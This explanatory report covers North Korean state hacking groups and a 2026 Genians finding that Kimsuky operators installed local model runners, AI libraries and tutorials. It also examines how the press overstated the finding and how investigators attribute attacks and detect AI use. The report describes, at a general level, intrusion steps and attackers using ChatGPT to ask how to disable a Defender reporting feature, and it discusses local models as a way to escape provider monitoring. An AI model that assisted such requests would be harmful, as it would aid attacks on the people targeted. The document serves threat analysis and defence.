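# North Korean hackers' use of AI and the warning of August 2026

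## Who are North Korea's hackers, and what terms does the warning use?

North Korea's government has its own hacking groups, which spy on foreign governments and companies and steal money, mostly cryptocurrency, for a state that sanctions have largely cut off from ordinary trade and banking. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that one of these groups, Kimsuky, was running artificial intelligence (AI) models on its own servers, and news outlets presented the finding as a warning of smarter and more deceptive attacks. The models are large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that write, translate, summarise and produce program code. Kimsuky has been active since at least 2012, a decade before such models became widely available, so most of what it does predates its use of AI.

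### The state behind the groups

Most of North Korea's hacking groups belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency, which Pyongyang formed in 2009 by merging several older spying and special-operations bodies. The US Treasury has tied the best-known groups to the Bureau, naming Lazarus, BlueNoroff and Andariel when it imposed sanctions on them in 2019, and Kimsuky in 2023. Outsiders know only roughly how the Bureau is organised, from defectors, indictments and the traces hackers leave on victims' machines. According to a 2022 US government advisory, the North Koreans who take remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities mostly answer to other bodies, many of them involved in the weapons programmes.

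North Korea's hackers have two main aims, espionage and money. Microsoft, which tracks the groups through its security products, says they spy to get information on weapons systems, sanctions and policy decisions that governments have not yet announced. The money comes from theft and IT wages, and helps pay for the country's weapons programmes.

A single group may both spy and raise money. Kimsuky is a spying group, but it has also stolen and laundered cryptocurrency to pay for its servers, according to *Kimsuky* (2019), an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of hacking techniques. Another group, Moonstone Sleet, broke into a company and two months later planted ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) there, demanding $6.6 million. Microsoft's *Moonstone Sleet emerges as new North Korean threat actor* (2024) took this as a sign that the group both gathers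 intelligence and raises revenue.

### Why one group has many names

Each security firm learns about attacks from its own customers' machines. Its analysts group intrusions that share tools, servers and habits, and give each cluster a name. Another firm, with different evidence, may group the intrusions differently, and it will choose its own name even if the clusters match.

Microsoft names hacking groups after weather. It calls every North Korean group "Sleet" and adds a word to tell them apart, as in Jade Sleet and Onyx Sleet. It gives a cluster it does not yet understand the provisional name "Storm" and a four-digit number. The security firm CrowdStrike calls North Korean groups "Chollima", after a winged horse of Korean legend. Google's Mandiant unit gives established groups from any country a number with the prefix APT, for "advanced persistent threat".

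The table covers the eight groups whose use of AI Microsoft rated in October 2026 in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft*.

| Group | Other names | Main aim | Usual targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimsuky | Emerald Sleet, APT43, Velvet Chollima | Espionage | South Korean government, think tanks and policy experts; similar targets in the US, Japan and Europe |
| Jade Sleet | TraderTraitor, UNC4899, Slow Pisces | Money | Cryptocurrency exchanges, their suppliers and staff |
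| Onyx Sleet | Andariel, APT45, Silent Chollima | Espionage, some money | Defence, energy and engineering in South Korea, India and the US |
| Pearl Sleet | Lawrencium (an older Microsoft name) | Little public detail | Little public detail |
| Sapphire Sleet | BlueNoroff, Genie Spider | Money | Banks, cryptocurrency firms and investors |
| Diamond Sleet | Lazarus, Labyrinth Chollima | Espionage, some money | Defence, technology and media companies; oil and gas |
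| Coral Sleet | Storm-1877 | Money | Software developers and their employers |
| Jasper Sleet | Storm-0287 | Money | Companies that hire remote IT staff |

Some of these entries are more settled than others. For example, Diamond Sleet's interest in oil and gas lapsed in 2023 and resumed only recently, according to *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), IntelFusions' summary of the Microsoft report.

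The names also don't match one to one. Microsoft's guide lists Labyrinth Chollima beside both Diamond Sleet and a ninth group, Citrine Sleet, so CrowdStrike had one cluster where Microsoft saw two. "Lazarus" is the loosest name. Some researchers use it for a single group and others, as MITRE notes, for all North Korean state hacking, so a headline about Lazarus may refer to almost any group in the table.

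Part of the confusion arises because the groups share people, code and equipment. Microsoft (2024) reported that Onyx Sleet shared infrastructure with a cluster called Storm-0530, and that both helped develop and use ransomware in 2021 and 2022. When Moonstone Sleet first appeared, it reused so much of Diamond Sleet's malware that the two were hard to tell apart, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New North Korean Hacking Group Identified by Microsoft*. A shared tool is therefore fair evidence that an attack is North Korean, but weaker evidence of which group carried it out.

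The groups also differ in size and in how tightly they are managed. On a Microsoft (2026) podcast, the company's analyst Greg Schlomer estimated that Jasper Sleet has thousands of operators, spread across cells that choose their own tools and tactics. He described Jade Sleet as a more bureaucratic, intelligence-style organisation.

### How much they steal

The usual figures for stolen cryptocurrency come from two companies, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, which trace payments on blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions. Governments rarely publish running totals.

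The most widely quoted figure for North Korea's crypto thefts in 2025 is $2.02 billion. It comes from Chainalysis's annual crime report, which attributed to North Korea about 59% of the more than $3.4 billion stolen worldwide, as Garcia reported in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025). The sum was 51% higher than in 2024, even though Chainalysis counted far fewer attacks. The theft of $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit made up nearly three quarters of it. TRM Labs put the worldwide total for 2025 lower, at a little over $2.7 billion, and attributed more than half of that to North Korea, according to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*. The firms decide for themselves which incidents to count and whom to blame, so a figure from one should not be compared with a figure from the other to show a trend.

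TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* gives the best available total for 2026, $7.4 billion stolen up to 30 October. That is 85% of the value of all cryptocurrency hacks worldwide that year, and more than half of what TRM has attributed to North Korea since 2017.

Almost all of the money stolen in 2026 was taken on the evening of 29 October, when thieves stole about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Chainalysis blamed TraderTraitor, which Microsoft calls Jade Sleet, in *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), and the FBI did the same within two days. Before that, the year had been unremarkable by North Korean standards. TRM had counted $643 million by the end of June, as Money.pl reported in *Korea Północna poluje na krypto. Skradziono setki milionów* (2026), and without Binance the total by October would be roughly $1 billion.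 Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion TRM has counted since 2017. Because a few large thefts make up so much of the money, yearly totals reveal very little about how successful the typical attack is.

Chainalysis attributes nearly 89% of 2026 crypto hacking losses to North Korean hackers and puts their total since 2021 at $13.24 billion. 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), the Taiwanese report that carried these figures, cautioned that it was unclear whether they included Binance. They very probably do, because TRM's total for all years since 2017 was only just past $6 billion in April, and Chainalysis is unlikely to have reached twice that without the October theft.

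The thieves do not keep everything they take. After the Binance theft, the companies that issue certain coins and one blockchain's security council froze nearly $2.7 billion. The attributions behind all these sums are the analysts' judgements, and North Korea rejects them. Its Foreign Ministry called TRM's earlier figures "absurd slander", as Roy reported in *North Korea denies TRM Labs data tying it to major crypto hacks*. The totals leave out the wages of the remote IT workers, which the same article put at nearly $800 million for 2024.

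### An ordinary intrusion in five steps

A typical attack needs no AI. Kimsuky's older campaigns are good examples because MITRE has catalogued them in detail.

The operators begin by choosing a target. They read an organisation's website and press releases to learn who works there and who reports to whom, and they collect e-mail addresses, including personal ones. They also follow likely victims on social media. For a group interested in Korean policy, a retired diplomat or university lecturer can be as useful as a serving official, and is often less protected.

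The hackers then send a lure. Kimsuky mostly uses spear phishing, which means deceptive messages tailored to a particular person or organisation. It sends them from hacked mailboxes or from web addresses that closely resemble a trusted institution's. The message carries a link or an attachment, often in the format of the Korean word processor Hangul. Many attacks include a decoy document, a normal-looking file that the victim sees while something else runs unseen. Jade Sleet prefers to pose as a recruiter and send a coding test, according to *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026).

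If the victim opens the file, it runs malware, which is software written to act against the interests of the computer's owner. The first piece is often small and only downloads others. Those may record keystrokes, copy passwords saved in the browser, hide the antivirus program's window and run again each time the computer starts.

Hackers can skip this step. By 2024 Onyx Sleet was getting in mainly through publicly known flaws in software that its victims had not yet updated, so nobody had to open anything. A fake login page can also steal login details without malware. In 2025 hackers published files taken from an operator. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) linked the operator to Kimsuky but also found signs of a Chinese connection. The files included imitations of South Korean government sites that captured users' login details as they typed them.

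Once installed, the malware contacts a command server, a computer or online account through which the attackers direct infected machines and collect data. Security reports often call this C2, short for "command and control". Onyx Sleet rents servers or uses cloud accounts that it has broken into. Kimsuky has used pages on Blogspot, a well-known free blogging service, traffic to which attracts little attention on an office network. The operators then use the first machine to look for others, sometimes by writing to the victim's colleagues from the victim's own account.

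The last step is theft. A spying group gathers documents, compresses and encrypts them, and sends them out through the command server. Sometimes it sets the victim's mailbox to forward all new mail. South Korean authorities said Andariel (Onyx Sleet) stole more than 1.2 terabytes of data from defence contractors.

When the hackers are after money, the first four steps are much the same, but the last is much faster. The Bybit thieves got in through a developer's computer at the company that supplied the exchange's wallet software. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that investigators looked into an engineer's compromised laptop after that theft. Once the funds were moving, the thieves had to exchange coins that an issuer can freeze for coins that nobody can. Chainalysis watched them convert $325 million in nearly 20 minutes for only $285 million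 in return. The first freezes came less than an hour after the theft began.

### The AI terms

Language models can help with most of these steps because so much of the work is reading, writing and programming. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) found that attackers of all kinds used them mainly to produce text, code and media. They used the models to draft lures, translate, summarise stolen data and debug malware, but still chose the targets and decided what to deploy themselves.

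Most people use a language model as an online service, and the company that provides it can see their requests, refuse them and close their accounts. Kimsuky used local models, which run on the user's own computer, so no outside company sees the requests. These were open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) so that anyone can run a copy.

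An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. With an ordinary chat model, a person reads each answer and decides what to do next. An agent can run a program, read the result and choose the next action itself, so it could in principle do some of the intrusion work that human operators now do by hand.

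## What did the August 2026 report find?

Genians published its report on 10 August 2026. Most of it describes Operation GitPower, the firm's name for a hacking campaign in which Kimsuky targeted embassies, military and security organisations and the cryptocurrency industry. The malware fetched its instructions from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The firm sees the campaign as a continuation of attacks it has followed for several years, and says Kimsuky's ways of breaking in have hardly changed. The new finding was that the attackers' own servers held software for running language models, components for building AI tools, and tutorials on how to use them.

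Genians had already reported in 2025 that Kimsuky used ChatGPT to fake a South Korean military identity card for a phishing e-mail, according to Fortune (2025). *North Korean Hacker Kim Sukki Launches AI-Powered Attack… Analysis by GENIANS, INC* (An, 2026), published when the new report came out, explained that most other known North Korean uses of AI were similar: hackers had used it to forge images and voices and to write lures. The 2026 report described how Kimsuky had started to run models itself.

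### How Genians got its evidence

Genians spent months tracking the campaign's command servers and analysing their logs. The attackers also used these servers to develop and test malware, manage stolen data and study AI, so the logs contain traces of their preparations as well as their attacks. A more careful group would have used separate servers for these jobs. The firm found other mistakes, such as a malware sample in a public GitHub repository that still contained an address the attackers had used for testing.

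Most of the evidence about local models consists of file and folder names. These can show that someone downloaded a program, and sometimes that they started it, because certain files appear only when a program first runs. They can't show what anyone asked a model or what it answered.

Other logs record an operator's keystrokes, copied text and the titles of open windows. Some of this material is associated with a GitHub account that attackers used in a campaign the security firm Fortinet had described in April. Genians does not explain who recorded the keystrokes. The operators may have recorded themselves by accident, since the logs show them testing one of their data-collecting scripts on their own machine.

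The file listings and the keyboard logs may come from different people or different computers. Genians treats them as evidence about one group, which is reasonable if it has identified the group correctly. But they don't show that the person who typed a particular request also had one of the local models open.

### The programs for running models

The server had traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. All three are model runners, programs that load and run language models. The user has to download a model separately.

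The evidence for Ollama is the clearest. A folder belonging to the server's administrator account contained a pair of authentication keys, which Ollama creates automatically the first time it starts, so somebody installed the program and ran it. The keys don't show how much that person used it.

Genians found a GPT4All installer, the folder that the program creates on installation, and a database file for LocalDocs, the program's document-search feature. LocalDocs uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method that searches a document collection and then has a model answer from the passages found. Genians says that GPT4All creates the database when a user configures LocalDocs, and calls the file direct evidence that the attackers tried to connect documents they held to an AI system.

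On that account, the database shows that someone set up document search, but not which documents they loaded, if any. They could have loaded stolen files, the group's own manuals or a page of test text. Even the set-up may have taken less effort than Genians suggests. Van Bortel (2024), in *gpt4all/gpt4all-chat/localdocs.h*, changed GPT4All so that indexing for LocalDocs starts once the user closes the program's first welcome window. If the feature starts by itself, the program may create the database even for people who never add a document. Examining the file would show whether the user added any, but Genians does not report its contents.

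The database also gives a rough date for the operators' use of GPT4All. Its name identifies it as version 3 of the format, which Treat matched to GPT4All 3.4.0 in *Localdocs fixes*, a revision of the program's code. That release came out no later than October 2024, and the operators ran the program at the time of the release or afterwards. The installer fits less well because the version number in its name is 0.4.2. It may belong to a different program, in which case the folder and the database are better evidence of GPT4All.

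The GPT4All folder also contained a list of models, which Genians takes as a sign of which ones the operators chose and ran. The firm doesn't name these models or describe the server's hardware. It mentions several model families, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, but only as examples of what Ollama can run. Without either detail, outsiders can't judge how useful the set-up was, because a model that fits on an ordinary computer is usually much weaker than one that needs a rack of specialised chips.

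The traces of Msty are an installer and, in another folder, the component that runs models on the user's own machine. They show that someone installed the program, but not that anyone used it. Msty can also connect to online services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so installing it doesn't necessarily mean that someone wanted to work offline.

The attackers had three programs for running AI models, and Genians infers from this that they were comparing different ways to run models. This is plausible, but someone who tried one program, disliked it and moved on to the next would have left the same files.

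### The parts for building AI tools

The operators had also collected libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, for the programming language C# and for .NET, Microsoft's platform for running C# programs. Kimsuky already works with .NET, and in this campaign it used AsyncRAT, a .NET program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

| Libraries on the server | What they do |
|---|---|
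| LLaMaSharp, with add-ons for graphics processors | Run a language model inside a C# program |
| Microsoft Semantic Kernel, Microsoft Agents and a LangChain connector | Let a program search documents with a model, or let a model plan steps and use tools |
| Microsoft.Extensions.AI | Gives a program one common way to use models from different suppliers |
| OpenAI and Azure OpenAI | Send requests to commercial models |

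Genians argues that nobody would gather this combination out of simple curiosity, and that the attackers meant to develop an AI tool for a specific purpose. The libraries do suggest that someone planned to write a program, since a person who only wanted to chat with a model would have no use for them. But the firm reports no finished tool, no code for one and no malware that contains these libraries, and it doesn't say what the purpose was.

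The libraries were in a subfolder of the server's Pictures folder, and Genians thinks the attackers put them there to make them less noticeable. This is one of its weaker inferences, because the tutorials were in the same part of the server and it is hard to see who the attackers would have been hiding study material from on a machine they controlled. The operators may instead have saved the libraries to use on a computer without an internet connection. Developers usually let their software download libraries automatically, and save them as separate files mainly for offline use. If so, any later work took place where Genians could not see it.

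Two compressed archives contained versions of Whisper, a speech-to-text model that OpenAI has released for anyone to use. The archives were found with a Korean guide to extracting text from audio files. Genians points out that a spying group could use Whisper to turn stolen recordings of calls and meetings into searchable text. But the firm doesn't mention finding any recordings or transcripts, and it published no evidence that the operators unpacked the archives.

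Genians considers the saved tutorials the strongest evidence of how far the group had got with AI. The operators had saved Korean blog and community pages on the subject. One explained how to run a language model from C#, with examples. Another showed how to create an image classifier, and a third was presented as a complete guide to getting started with machine learning in C#. People who already know how to build AI tools rarely collect introductions like these. But Genians doesn't say how many people used the server, so the pages may reflect the skills of only one or two operators.

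### What the operators typed

The keyboard logs give a better idea of how the operators used AI. The operators used Cursor, a coding assistant that writes and edits code. Genians found several Cursor installers in a downloads folder and saw the program running on an operator's machine. In one case, the operator edited a document in Cursor whose title referred to Pump.fun, a site for launching cryptocurrency tokens, and then checked a PDF in a web browser. In another, the operator used Cursor to look at the results of a malware test.

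It is unclear how much of this work the AI did. Cursor is also an ordinary editor, and a person can change a file in it without asking the AI for anything. The Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities* reports the company's announcement that the operators edited attack documents with Cursor and reviewed the results generated by AI. The published log entries show the editing and the reviewing, but no request to the assistant.

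The record is more complete for ChatGPT. An operator typed a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, and translated it into English with Google Translate. Genians repeated the translation and got exactly the text in the log. The operator then pasted text and pressed Enter in a browser window titled "ChatGPT". The request therefore very probably reached the service, although Genians doesn't report what ChatGPT answered.

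Search records on the command server show the same habit of translating a Korean question into English and giving the translation to ChatGPT. The records include questions about where to find people who use bitcoin and how hackers attack through documents that exploit software flaws. An experienced attacker should not need to ask either question, which fits with the beginners' tutorials.

Another request is more worrying but less certain. An operator, again writing in Korean, asked someone or something to check whether certain material exposed personal information. The operator's list included passwords and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets, Gmail logins and a history of website registrations. The operator asked for careful work and as much detail as possible, and translated the request into English.

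It reads like a request to a chatbot about stolen data, but the logs contain no record of the operator pasting it into an AI service. Genians says only that it can't rule out that this happened. It is also unclear from the logs what the material was. Someone who has just broken into a computer would have an obvious reason to ask such a question, but the operator could also have been checking a test file or writing to an English-speaking contact.

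Some readers treated this possibility as fact. *THE OFFLINE TURN*, from the pseudonymous newsletter cyberwarrior76, described the text as a request for an AI system to search a collection of documents. It concluded from the text and the GPT4All database that searching stolen files with AI was already an operational technique, but no published log connects the text to the database. The newsletter is more careful elsewhere, calling the evidence credible but uncorroborated and warning against reports that Kimsuky already runs AI-driven attacks.

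### What Genians concluded

Genians judged that the group was at the stage of researching and learning about AI. In its view, the attackers had gone beyond one-off experiments and were learning how to fit existing models and frameworks into their own tools. The firm expects them to use AI to develop malware, analyse data and improve their attacks.

The report found no evidence that the hackers were training their own models. The logs contained neither the large datasets that training requires nor the files it produces, such as a fine-tuned model (an existing model trained further on chosen examples). We can infer little from this about North Korea's activity beyond the server, because training usually takes powerful, expensive hardware, and a machine that also controls malware would be an odd place to do it.

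Based on the software it found, Genians also says Kimsuky might next save analysts time by using document search to find the valuable parts of a large haul of stolen files, transcribe stolen audio, and build agents into its C# programs. The firm doesn't report seeing the group do any of these.

Making decoy documents is the only use of AI that Genians reports in actual attacks. It judges that Kimsuky has repeatedly used AI-made decoys since the start of 2026. But it doesn't say which model produced them or connect them with the local models on the server.

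The finding that the operators were still learning seems well supported, because several kinds of evidence point to it and a security company has little reason to make an attacker look inexperienced. The claim that they were preparing to integrate AI into their attacks is harder to assess, because it depends on what they intended. A folder of libraries and tutorials could come from an organised project with a deadline, or from a couple of operators curious about a new technology. I expect state hackers to have a practical purpose either way, but the logs don't show how much their superiors had invested in the effort.

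Genians also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a product that detects attacks by what programs do on a computer, and the report ends by showing how that product would have caught this campaign. This is normal for the industry and doesn't cast doubt on the file listings, but it is a reason to be more sceptical of the firm's broader claims about how dangerous the group is becoming.

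### How the press reported it

Reuters gave one of the more careful accounts. The Irish Examiner ran its story as *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* and the Deccan Chronicle as *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026). Reuters correctly described Ollama, GPT4All and Msty as tools for running models, and wrote that the software Kimsuky had collected "could" help automate attacks. It also warned that nobody had been able to verify the findings independently. Its one overstatement was the word "built", since the group had mostly installed other people's programs.

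The warning about verification matters more for the AI findings than for the rest of the report. Genians published 46 file fingerprints and seven server addresses, which other security firms can compare with their own records of attacks to check the malware. These don't help much with the AI findings, which depend on logs that the public can see only in the firm's screenshots and transcriptions. According to An, Genians also shared its findings with a threat-intelligence network run by the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body. Some outside specialists may therefore have seen more.

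Several outlets confused the runners with models. The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* called them "open models", and TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* called them "three LLMs". This obscures the fact that Genians never named a model. The "experts" in TechRadar's headline were the staff of one company. TechRadar also wrote "text-to-speech" where the report has speech-to-text. Speech-to-text software only transcribes recordings, whereas text-to-speech software produces artificial voices, which a hacker could use to deceive people on the phone.

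The OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, wrongly lists GPT-4 among the group's models, apparently because its name is similar to GPT4All. GPT-4 is an OpenAI model that outsiders can't download and run. The entry also classes the case as an incident on the grounds that AI played a pivotal role in espionage, theft and fraud, which Genians did not show.

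Other reports got the software right but overstated what the attackers had done with it. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) began by saying that Kimsuky was using local AI systems to target cryptocurrency and financial firms. The August report describes both local AI systems and attacks on those firms, but it doesn't show that the group used the systems in the attacks. The Block later clarified that Kimsuky was integrating existing models, not creating new ones.

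Some of the exaggeration may have started with the company's announcement or its translation. The Asia Business Daily wrote that Kimsuky had used its local models to analyse stolen documents and partly automate its attacks. An, covering the same announcement, called the set-up an attempt to do these things, which is closer to the evidence. Korean readers also got the story indirectly, through ZDNet Korea's *북한 해커 김수키, 로컬 LLM 구축…Ollama·GPT4All 흔적 확인* (2026), which carried the byline "AI editor" and retold an article in the British outlet The Register about the South Korean firm's report.

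The most common overstatement was about the group's motive. TechRadar said Kimsuky ran models locally to evade monitoring, and The Next Web said the hackers wanted to avoid the safety filters of commercial services. Genians had said only that the privacy of local models would make them attractive to state hackers. That is a sensible guess, particularly since AI companies close the accounts of hackers they catch, but Genians published no message or note from the hackers explaining their reasons.

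The operators' behaviour also doesn't fit very well with the idea that they were trying to hide from American technology companies. The same group asked ChatGPT about disabling a security feature, used Cursor, and collected libraries for connecting its programs to OpenAI's models. Even the request about wallet passwords went through Google Translate. The operators may have wanted local models only for the most sensitive documents, or they may have liked them because they were free.

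## How do investigators tell who the operators are and whether they used AI?

The August findings depend on judging who is behind an attack, which is called attribution, and whether the hackers used AI and for what. An investigator can be right about one and wrong about the other. Investigators can't tell who owns a server from the AI software on it, and even if the owner is North Korean, they may have written all the malware on it by hand.

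### How Genians linked the operators to Kimsuky

The technical evidence for who ran the campaign is mostly its resemblance to earlier campaigns. When the malware downloads its next component, the first few bytes of the file make it look like a Rich Text Format document. The malware changes those bytes back to those of a compressed file, then unpacks the file and runs it. Genians matched this trick to a campaign that researchers had described in February 2024 and attributed to Kimsuky. The firm also sees continuity with a 2023 campaign called FlowerPower, which likewise used PowerShell, Windows' scripting language, and kept its files in online code repositories.

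The disguise is better evidence than a common habit, such as sending malicious attachments, because it is more specific. But it has been public since 2024, so anyone could have copied it, and its value as evidence depends on whether the 2024 attribution was right. North Korean groups also borrow from each other. *Kimsuky targets organizations with PebbleDash-based tools*, published by the security company Kaspersky, says that Kimsuky has used the PebbleDash malware since at least 2021 but that Lazarus had it first.

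The keyboard logs include a malware test in which the uploaded file's name had the same format that the campaign's data-collecting script produces. This connects the person typing to the malware, so the logs very probably come from someone who worked on it rather than from one of its victims.

Genians found several other clues, most of which are weak individually.

| Clue | Why it fits | Why it isn't proof |
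|---|---|---|
| A tool for making malicious shortcut files | Kimsuky and another North Korean group, APT37, have long used such files | Anyone can download the tool; Genians gives it limited weight |
| "Arirang" listed as the computer's manufacturer | North Korea has phones and tablets of this brand | An owner can edit the entry; Genians says it doesn't settle what the machine was |
| Astrill VPN, a service that hides a user's location | North Korean IT workers often use it | Anyone can buy it; Genians calls it inconclusive on its own |
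| Chinese-language WPS Office | Some North Korean hackers work from China | It is ordinary office software there |

A person working in China would quite likely have both Chinese office software and a VPN, so finding both is only slightly stronger evidence than finding one. The office software is more useful for connecting the operator to the attacks, because the same product name appears in the hidden data of two decoy documents.

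### What the typing shows

The language evidence is stronger. On a Korean keyboard, each letter key has a Latin letter and a Korean one. The logs recorded the Latin letters even when the operator was typing Korean, so the entries looked like gibberish. For example, 암호 ("password") would appear as "dkagh". Genians converted the entries using the standard South Korean layout and got complete sentences.

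This shows that the operator wrote Korean, but not whether the operator was North Korean. The North has its own keyboard standard, with some letters in different places, but Genians points out that North Korean hackers may still use the southern layout on Korean-language Windows.

The operator's spelling suggests a North Korean writer. North Korean spelling keeps an "r" sound at the start of many words where South Korean spelling drops or changes it. The operator wrote 리력 for "history" and 리용 for "use", where a South Korean would write 이력 and 이용. The operator kept these spellings when going back over the text with the Backspace key, so they were probably habits rather than typing errors.

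An impostor who knew North Korean spelling could have typed this way, but they would have had to keep it up on their own machine, even while correcting mistakes, in questions that no victim was meant to see. It is more likely that the operator was an ethnic Korean from China, because the Korean minority there follows spelling rules close to the North's and might well use Chinese office software. The main evidence against this is the malware's resemblance to earlier Kimsuky attacks and the "Arirang" entry.

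Investigators have to consider that clues may be planted. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it, and the record matched one in malware from Lazarus. Kaspersky's *The Olympic false flag* recounts that researchers at first blamed Lazarus, but looked again because the motive and some of the methods didn't fit. A manual check showed that the record didn't match the program's code, and Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had deliberately copied it from North Korean samples. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

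### The workstation that divided the experts

The contents of a whole working computer are harder to fake, but experts can still disagree about what they mean. In August 2025, for example, hackers using the names Saber and cyb0rg published an operator's files. According to Intel 471's *The Phrack leak* (2025), the hackers took the files from a virtual workstation and a rented server, and said the owner probably worked for Kimsuky.

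DomainTools agreed with high confidence that the operator was North Korean, citing the South Korean targets, the Korean text in the files and a clock set to Pyongyang's time zone. AhnLab's *Larva-25010* concluded instead, from the same files, that the operator had worked with Kimsuky but spoke Chinese and no Korean. The operator worked from nine to six on weekdays and took public holidays off.

AhnLab's reading fits the evidence better. Seoul and Pyongyang share a time zone, so anyone attacking South Korea might set their clock to it. Much of the Korean text came from South Korean documents and systems, so it reveals little about the operator's own language. The browser history shows the operator repeatedly using Google Translate to turn Korean into Chinese, according to The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government, But Was It Really North Korea?* (2025). A Korean speaker would have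 little reason to do that. Even the DomainTools report, in an appendix, describes the operator as probably a Chinese hacker who imitated or collaborated with Kimsuky.

The Diplomat found broad agreement that the operations were run from China, but no agreement on who had ordered them. The South Korean security firm S2W thought a direct link to Kimsuky was unlikely. Saber believed the operator was Chinese and worked for both the Chinese and North Korean governments. Other theories were that North Korea had hired Chinese contractors, or that Chinese hackers were trying to frame North Korea.

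Unlike the operator in the 2025 files, the operator in the Genians logs wrote in Korean and translated it into English. This makes the case for a Korean-speaking operator much stronger in 2026 than it was in 2025. However, outside researchers don't have the full logs, so they can't test Genians' conclusion the way they could test the 2025 attribution. The 2025 files were public, and AhnLab challenged the original attribution within three weeks.

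### Can one machine speak for a whole group?

Even if the operators were North Korean and used Kimsuky's malware, they may not have been typical of the group. Analysts outside North Korea don't know how Kimsuky divides its work. According to Securelist, one actor probably controls both malware families it studied, but it attributes the attacks only to "Kimsuky-affiliated clusters", with medium-high confidence.

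Investigators know more about one North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency from software developers, because it accidentally exposed a database it used to track its staff's results. *Inside Lazarus*, a study for the security firm Expel (Hutchins, 2026), found six team numbers and 31 campaign codes in the data. If each code belongs to one person, the group has 31 operators. Two other teams, whose numbers suggest a common origin, ran entirely separate servers.

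If Kimsuky has a similar structure, the team that Genians observed could be well ahead of the group's other teams in using AI, or well behind them.

### Which evidence of AI use is strongest?

The best evidence usually comes from an AI company's account records, because these can include the hackers' requests and the model's answers or refusals. Microsoft, working with OpenAI, observed Kimsuky using language models to research publicly known software flaws. Account records don't show what the hackers did with an answer, and each company sees only its own service. After Expel reported heavy AI use by the cryptocurrency thieves, OpenAI replied that it had found only limited use of ChatGPT. Both companies can be right, because the thieves also used Cursor. The company must also recognise that an account belongs to hackers, which is itself an attribution problem.

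Files and logs on the operators' own machines are the next best evidence. They can reveal the use of local models, which account records can't. The Genians logs, for example, show an operator typing a question about Microsoft Defender into a ChatGPT window. But most traces on such a machine show only that someone installed a program, and even a recorded request is hard to connect to a particular attack.

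Prompts that hackers leave on open servers are rarer than account records, but can be even better evidence about a particular piece of malware. An account record might show hundreds of requests without identifying any finished program. Hutchins could confirm that AI had written two new tools because the operators had leaked some of the prompts they used to make them. However, both tools were still in development, and this kind of evidence is only available for operators careless enough to leak their prompts.

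The style of code or documents is much weaker evidence. Check Point Research's *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* (2026) examined a script from Konni, another group with links to North Korea. The researchers noted its tidy structure and clear explanations but didn't consider these sufficient, and gave more weight to a leftover comment marking where the user should insert a project identifier. Chatbots often leave such instructions in the code they write, but online tutorials often include them too, and a programmer may have copied the code from one. Style also can't show how much a person later changed what an AI wrote.

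Speed and volume are usually the weakest evidence of AI use. Microsoft found more than 100 lure documents from Onyx Sleet, some produced dozens at a time within minutes, and judged that an AI platform had very probably made them, according to IntelFusions. No person can write that fast, so the group must have automated the work. But the speed doesn't show that it used a language model, because office software has long been able to fill a template with names and details from a spreadsheet. A better test would be whether the wording varies between documents in ways that a template couldn't produce. An increase in a group's operations is also weak evidence, because the group may have hired more people.

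### A worked example

In 2025 Kimsuky began using HelloDoor, a backdoor (a program that gives attackers continuing access to a computer). Its debugging messages contained emoji, which Securelist took as a sign that a language model had written the messages. Hutchins explains that this is a reasonable clue because most programmers find emoji a nuisance to type on a desktop keyboard, while some AI tools add them freely.

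Investigators can use Bayes' rule to work out how much such a clue should change their minds. They start with the odds that AI wrote the program, then multiply them by how many times more likely the clue is to appear in AI-written code than in human-written code.

Suppose that emoji appear in 60% of AI-written malware and 5% of human-written malware. These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented. Emoji are then twelve times likelier in AI-written code. If the investigator thought at first that the two explanations were equally likely, the calculation is:

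1:1 × 12 = 12:1

Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 12/13, or about 92%.

The result depends heavily on how common AI-written malware was to begin with. If only one in ten of the group's programs were AI-written, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and rise to 12 to 9, or about 57%. An investigator who considers the emoji but not this starting rate will be far too confident.

Investigators can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the program has long, formal comments that are also twelve times more likely in AI-written code, multiplying again would give odds of 144 to 1, or a probability of more than 99%, that AI wrote it. But the tools that add emoji often write long comments too, so an investigator who has already counted the emoji should give the comments much less weight.

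Misspellings in HelloDoor's messages, such as "decrytion", can lower the odds that AI wrote the program, because a language model would rarely produce them. If such errors were half as likely in AI-written code as in human-written code, the odds of 12 to 1 would fall to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. Securelist offers a simpler explanation, that a person added the faulty messages by hand before or after using AI. In that case, a person and an AI both wrote parts of the program.

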